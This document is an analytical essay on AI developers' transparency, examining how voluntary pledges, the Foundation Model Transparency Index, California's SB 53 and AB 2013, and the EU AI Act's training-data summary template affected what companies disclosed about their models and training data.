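In July 2023, seven developers promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model, covering safety tests, limitations and effects on problems such as bias. The promise applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, so OpenAI arguably did not break it when it said a couple of years later that GPT-4.1 needed no system card.

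At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to be open about how they carried out their safety commitments. According to Fortune (2025), they made an exception for cases where openness would create risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. Each company could decide when this applied. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told Fortune that companies had made similar pledges under a code of conduct adopted by the G7 countries.

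The promises in the White House announcement can't have started the practice of publishing system cards. OpenAI published its GPT-4 card four months before the announcement, and Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 in the same month as the announcement.

The White House commitments may still have led other companies to publish risk test results. The 2025 Index gave companies a point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results with it, which closely matches the commitments. Of the six scored companies that had signed, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point, and Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Of the seven that had not signed, only AI21 Labs earned it. The signatories did better, but Anthropic and OpenAI already published such results, so IBM is the only likely case of influence.

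The companies that signed the commitments also weren't more open in general. In the 2024 Index, the eight signatories averaged about 54 points and the other six developers about 63. The commitments were about safety, so a low score didn't break them, but a company could clearly sign them and remain fairly secretive.

California has since made some of this compulsory through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must publish a report with each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Those with the highest revenues must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

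A developer can meet these duties in a system card or a model card, and the California statute names both. This is one of the clearest traces of the 2018 template in law. Legislators were evidently working with a kind of document that researchers had made familiar, though this doesn't prove that Mitchell and colleagues caused the law. The law may also help explain why disputes over missing cards, like those that followed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, were less prominent in 2026.

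A second California law, AB 2013, took effect at the same time and covers training data. Developers must post a general description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. Several of these required disclosures resemble questions in the 2018 datasheet. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closer to SB 53 and concerns safety plans and serious incident reporting.

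None of these state laws was in force when the Index team finished its 2025 scores. Companies sometimes act before a deadline, but average scores were falling as these deadlines approached, so early compliance can't have raised scores much.

### The European duty to describe training data

The European Union's AI Act goes further on training data because its requirements come with a standard form, published in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer "general-purpose AI models", roughly the Act's term for foundation models, have had to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, the summary is partly meant to help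 people exercise their rights over copyright and personal data. Slaughter and May, a law firm, says a company must publish the summary on its own website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the day it releases the model in the EU.

The Act requires little else to be public. Developers give most of the other information it covers to regulators or to businesses that build on their models. Thirteen independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply, but for public disclosure it only encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation.

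Companies that had signed at least part of the Code averaged 45 points in the 2025 Index, against 34 for the others. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls to 38. The Code came out after scoring had begun, and Wan and colleagues don't think it had affected how much companies disclosed. They do see an effect on substance, as Google added harmful manipulation, a risk the Code also names, to its safety framework.

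For the first year, nobody could enforce the EU AI Act's duty to publish a summary. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the EU's AI Office gained its powers to investigate and enforce on 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Researchers can therefore compare what companies did in that first year with what they did once fines were possible.

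The leading developers did very little under the duty alone. In March 2026, seven months after it began, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published training data summaries on the official template. Some companies had put a paragraph or two about training data in other documents.

More summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, where two of the three *Quality Assessment* authors work, search for the summaries and grade them. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count on 7 August. By late 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models for which the researchers had found none. Some of the increase comes from new models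 and further searching. Even so, companies responded much more to the enforcement date than to the date the duty to publish began, which makes the law the best explanation for these documents.

### Which companies published a summary

The law led some companies to disclose information when the Index had not. The table shows the points each company earned in 2025 for disclosing how it acquired its data and what the data contained, alongside the lab's later grades for one of the company's EU summaries.

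| Company | Points on data in the 2025 Index (of 17) | EU summary graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 17 | None found | – | – |
| Writer | 9 | None found | – | – |
| Meta | 5 | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Google | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 3 | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Amazon | 2 | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
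| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | 0 | Image and video models | D | D+ |
| Mistral | 0 | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | 0 | Grok 4.5 | C | C |

Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclosed almost nothing about their data in 2025, and the Index team had asked each of them for a report and received none. All three have since published data summaries. Meta and DeepSeek have also published summaries and, like Midjourney, did so without having signed the Code of Practice.

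Surprisingly, the two companies at the top of the table had missing summaries. The lab found none for four of IBM's Granite models or for two of Writer's, including Palmyra X5, which earned Writer second place in the Index. Both companies had signed the Code. IBM has published more about its data than almost any other company, so this looks more like a failure to fill in the right form than a decision to disclose less. Still, the missing summaries suggest that a good score in the Index is a poor guide to whether a company will comply with a disclosure law.

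The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some entries are disputable. For example, the list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although Google says its Gemini 3 Pro summary covers that model. The published summaries are also hard to find. The researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's by chance on separate web pages, and OpenAI's through a general help page about the AI Act.

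The highest grades went mostly to small developers, many of them European. Pleias got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss public consortium behind the Apertus models got an A and an A+, which shows that the form can be filled in well. These developers have less money for lawyers than OpenAI, but they also have fewer secrets and less reason to fear lawsuits.

### What Google and Anthropic added

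Google's answers are fairly comparable, although they concern different models. In 2025 it earned no points for the size, languages or subject matter of Gemini 2.5's training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google last updated it on 2 July 2026, a month before enforcement began and at least seven months after the first model in the family went on sale in the EU.

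In the summary, Google ticked the largest band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an online dataset of such answers. Google put the model's knowledge cutoff at January 2025. It also said that it trains AI models on users' chats with its Gemini apps, and that it obtained private datasets covering educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics.

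Google mostly gave descriptions where the form has a space for names. It was supposed to list large public datasets but named none. It was also supposed to summarise the most relevant internet domains it had crawled (the websites its software had copied). Google answered that these were public websites "across educational, government, legal, and research sectors", and used much the same phrase in three other places on the form. A newspaper could not tell from these answers whether Google had trained on its articles.

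Google's answer about why it crawls the web is also odd. It mentions search indexes, other products and "analysis", but not training AI. Google acknowledges that use further down, where it describes a setting that lets publishers keep their content out of Gemini's training.

Much of Google's EU summary was already public. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, in which Google listed user data, AI-generated data, and data it acquires or generates "in the course of its business operations, or directly from its workforce". Google reused that wording in the summary. The summary therefore added fairly little, mainly the size bands and a few details about private and synthetic data.

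Google also covered at least eight models in one document. In it, Google said it had used "the Gemini 3 family" to generate some of the training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, so readers can't tell which model produced data for which.

Anthropic avoided this problem by publishing separate summaries for different models, which the AI Accountability Lab says often show important technical and legal differences. The lab has found summaries for nine of Anthropic's newer releases but none for six slightly older ones, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

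For the Index, Anthropic had relied on a passage in its Claude 4 system card that listed types of sources but not quantities. The lab's criticisms suggest that Anthropic's EU summaries are not much more specific. The researchers object to phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a given date, and they found nothing about which websites Anthropic had crawled. Crawling is a sensitive subject for the company because Reddit sued it in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude.

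As far as the lab could tell in August, no other provider had named the sites it crawled either. The template's unclear instructions are part of the reason. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that developers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawl, but that it was unclear whether to count text, images and other content separately or together. He suggested that the vague wording might encourage companies to disclose less. However, it does not seem to justify listing no domains at all.

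### A low minimum

The Commission calls its template a "common minimal baseline", and it can require less than fairly open companies were already disclosing. The middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one company's dataset could be 10,000 times as large as another's and fall in the same band. The 1.2 trillion tokens that AI21 Labs reported to the Index and the roughly 4 trillion that Writer reported would both fall in it. Meta earned the Index's point for disclosing the size of Llama 4's training data, but in its EU summary for the newer Muse Spark, it reported only that the text exceeded 10 trillion tokens.

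The form also leaves out subjects that researchers have asked about since 2018, such as data workers' pay, computing power, energy and cost. Companies can disclose less about licensed data than about other sources. Open Future thinks the Commission's form is much weaker than the version Open Future had proposed, partly because it accepts approximate ranges.

Still, every company now has to answer the same questions for each new model it sells in Europe, whether or not researchers ask. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its data in 2024 and stopped in 2025, losing only a few points in a ranking as a result. A company that leaves an answer out of its EU summary risks a fine, if the AI Office is willing to impose one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds it hard to predict how the office will use its powers.

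### Lawsuits, secrets and security

Developers' reasons for withholding information also help to separate the possible causes. If they mainly fear lawsuits, they should say least about where their data came from. If they mainly fear competitors, they should also hide how much computing power they used and how the model is designed, which few people would sue over. If they worry about security, they should say little about their defences.

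The reasons companies gave in writing for withholding information mostly concern competition. In the 2025 Index, Anthropic repeatedly answered that the information is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave this answer on very different subjects, so readers can't tell whether any particular fact would help a competitor. Google gave a more specific reason for withholding details of its computing power, writing that exact numbers "could help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach".

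Fear of competitors is a good explanation for the evidence on computing power, since the developers thought to use the most disclose the least. It is a less convincing reason to hide the mix of languages in the training data or the names of public datasets any competitor could download.

The size and type of company seem to matter less. Wan and colleagues report that established technology firms averaged 46.4 points and start-ups 35.6, but the first figure leaves out xAI, which they count as an established firm. With xAI included, their published scores average 41 for established firms and 40 for start-ups.

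Google's worry that attackers could tamper with its data sources is reasonable for websites that a company will crawl again, especially those anyone can edit. It doesn't explain why Google withheld totals and proportions, which an attacker could hardly use. Security worries also didn't stop Google and Anthropic from describing how they protect their models' weights.

Google's published reasons don't mention lawsuits, although some developers had told the Index team in 2024 that they feared them. A company has good reason not to put that fear in writing, because an opponent could quote it in court. Companies' published reasons are therefore incomplete evidence of their actual reasons.

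The legal risk is large. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright lawsuit brought by authors. Bommasani and colleagues add that training data may contain private information or illegal images, which would create further liability.

The EU summaries support the view that lawsuits keep companies quiet about data. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries it had read in August named any of the sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Bria AI and Adobe, which make image generators and advertise their use of licensed pictures, got higher grades for usefulness than any company in the table above. Developers with less to fear from copyright holders seem to find the form easier to fill in, although two companies are only weak evidence.

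Bommasani and colleagues suggest that compulsory disclosure could overcome these incentives. That seems right for competition, because a company loses less by revealing something when all its rivals must reveal it too. Compulsory disclosure works less well for lawsuits, because a developer that names a pirated source on an official form gives evidence to the people who might sue it, whatever its competitors do. Developers can be expected to give vague answers unless regulators punish vagueness or lawmakers settle what companies may train on.

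### Did the Index influence the law?

If the Index helped to bring about these laws, outside researchers deserve some credit for the summaries too. Wan and colleagues claim that lawmakers incorporated the 2023 edition into major policy efforts, such as the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act.

The order of events in Europe counts against a large role for the Index. The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act in June 2023, four months before the Index's first edition came out. That version already required developers of foundation models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. It also called for documentation of data sources, computing power and training time. In the same month, Stanford researchers including Bommasani and Klyman graded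 ten developers against Parliament's draft, so at that stage the law was influencing the researchers.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, so the Index could have affected the text for about two months. The public summary did become broader after June, covering all training content instead of only copyrighted material. That is consistent with an effect of the Index, but copyright holders and campaigners were also pressing for disclosure. Wan and colleagues cite no negotiator or drafting document to support their claim. Without one, the strongest conclusion that seems justified is that the Index gave supporters of an existing proposal some useful evidence.

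The timing works better for the American bill, which members of Congress introduced in December 2023. But a bill imposes no duties unless it becomes law, so it can't explain any disclosure.

Bommasani's work on the Code of Practice is a more direct connection, since he leads the Index and was one of the Code's 13 authors. One would expect him to support the passage encouraging companies to make their documentation public, though nothing published shows who proposed it. Even if he did, his influence would have come from helping to write the Code as an expert. Other researchers could not get the same result by publishing a ranking, unless the ranking got them invited to do the same.

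The law has also influenced the Index. Wan and colleagues deliberately matched their 2025 questions on data to the categories in the EU template. They had finished reviewing the questions by April 2025, three months before the Commission published the final template, so they presumably worked from an earlier draft. The overlap is therefore not evidence that regulators copied the researchers.

The overlap between the Index's questions and the EU template will make the next edition harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues expect the legal duty to raise scores from 2026 onwards. If companies paste answers from their EU summaries into the Index's form, the average score on training data could rise without the Index having caused it. Questions the template doesn't cover, such as those on computing power and data workers' pay, would then be a better test of the researchers' influence.

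Researchers may have more effect by checking compliance with a law than by asking for disclosure before the law exists. The AI Accountability Lab says it is sharing its findings with the AI Office. According to a press report the lab cites, the office was investigating the summaries in late 2026. In August, the lab complained that it could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and named DeepSeek and Tencent among those without one. The lab's later list includes both companies.

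The lab may have found documents that already existed, and the threat of fines would have pushed both companies to publish. The lab also complained in August that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by late 2026 it still hadn't found one for Sol.
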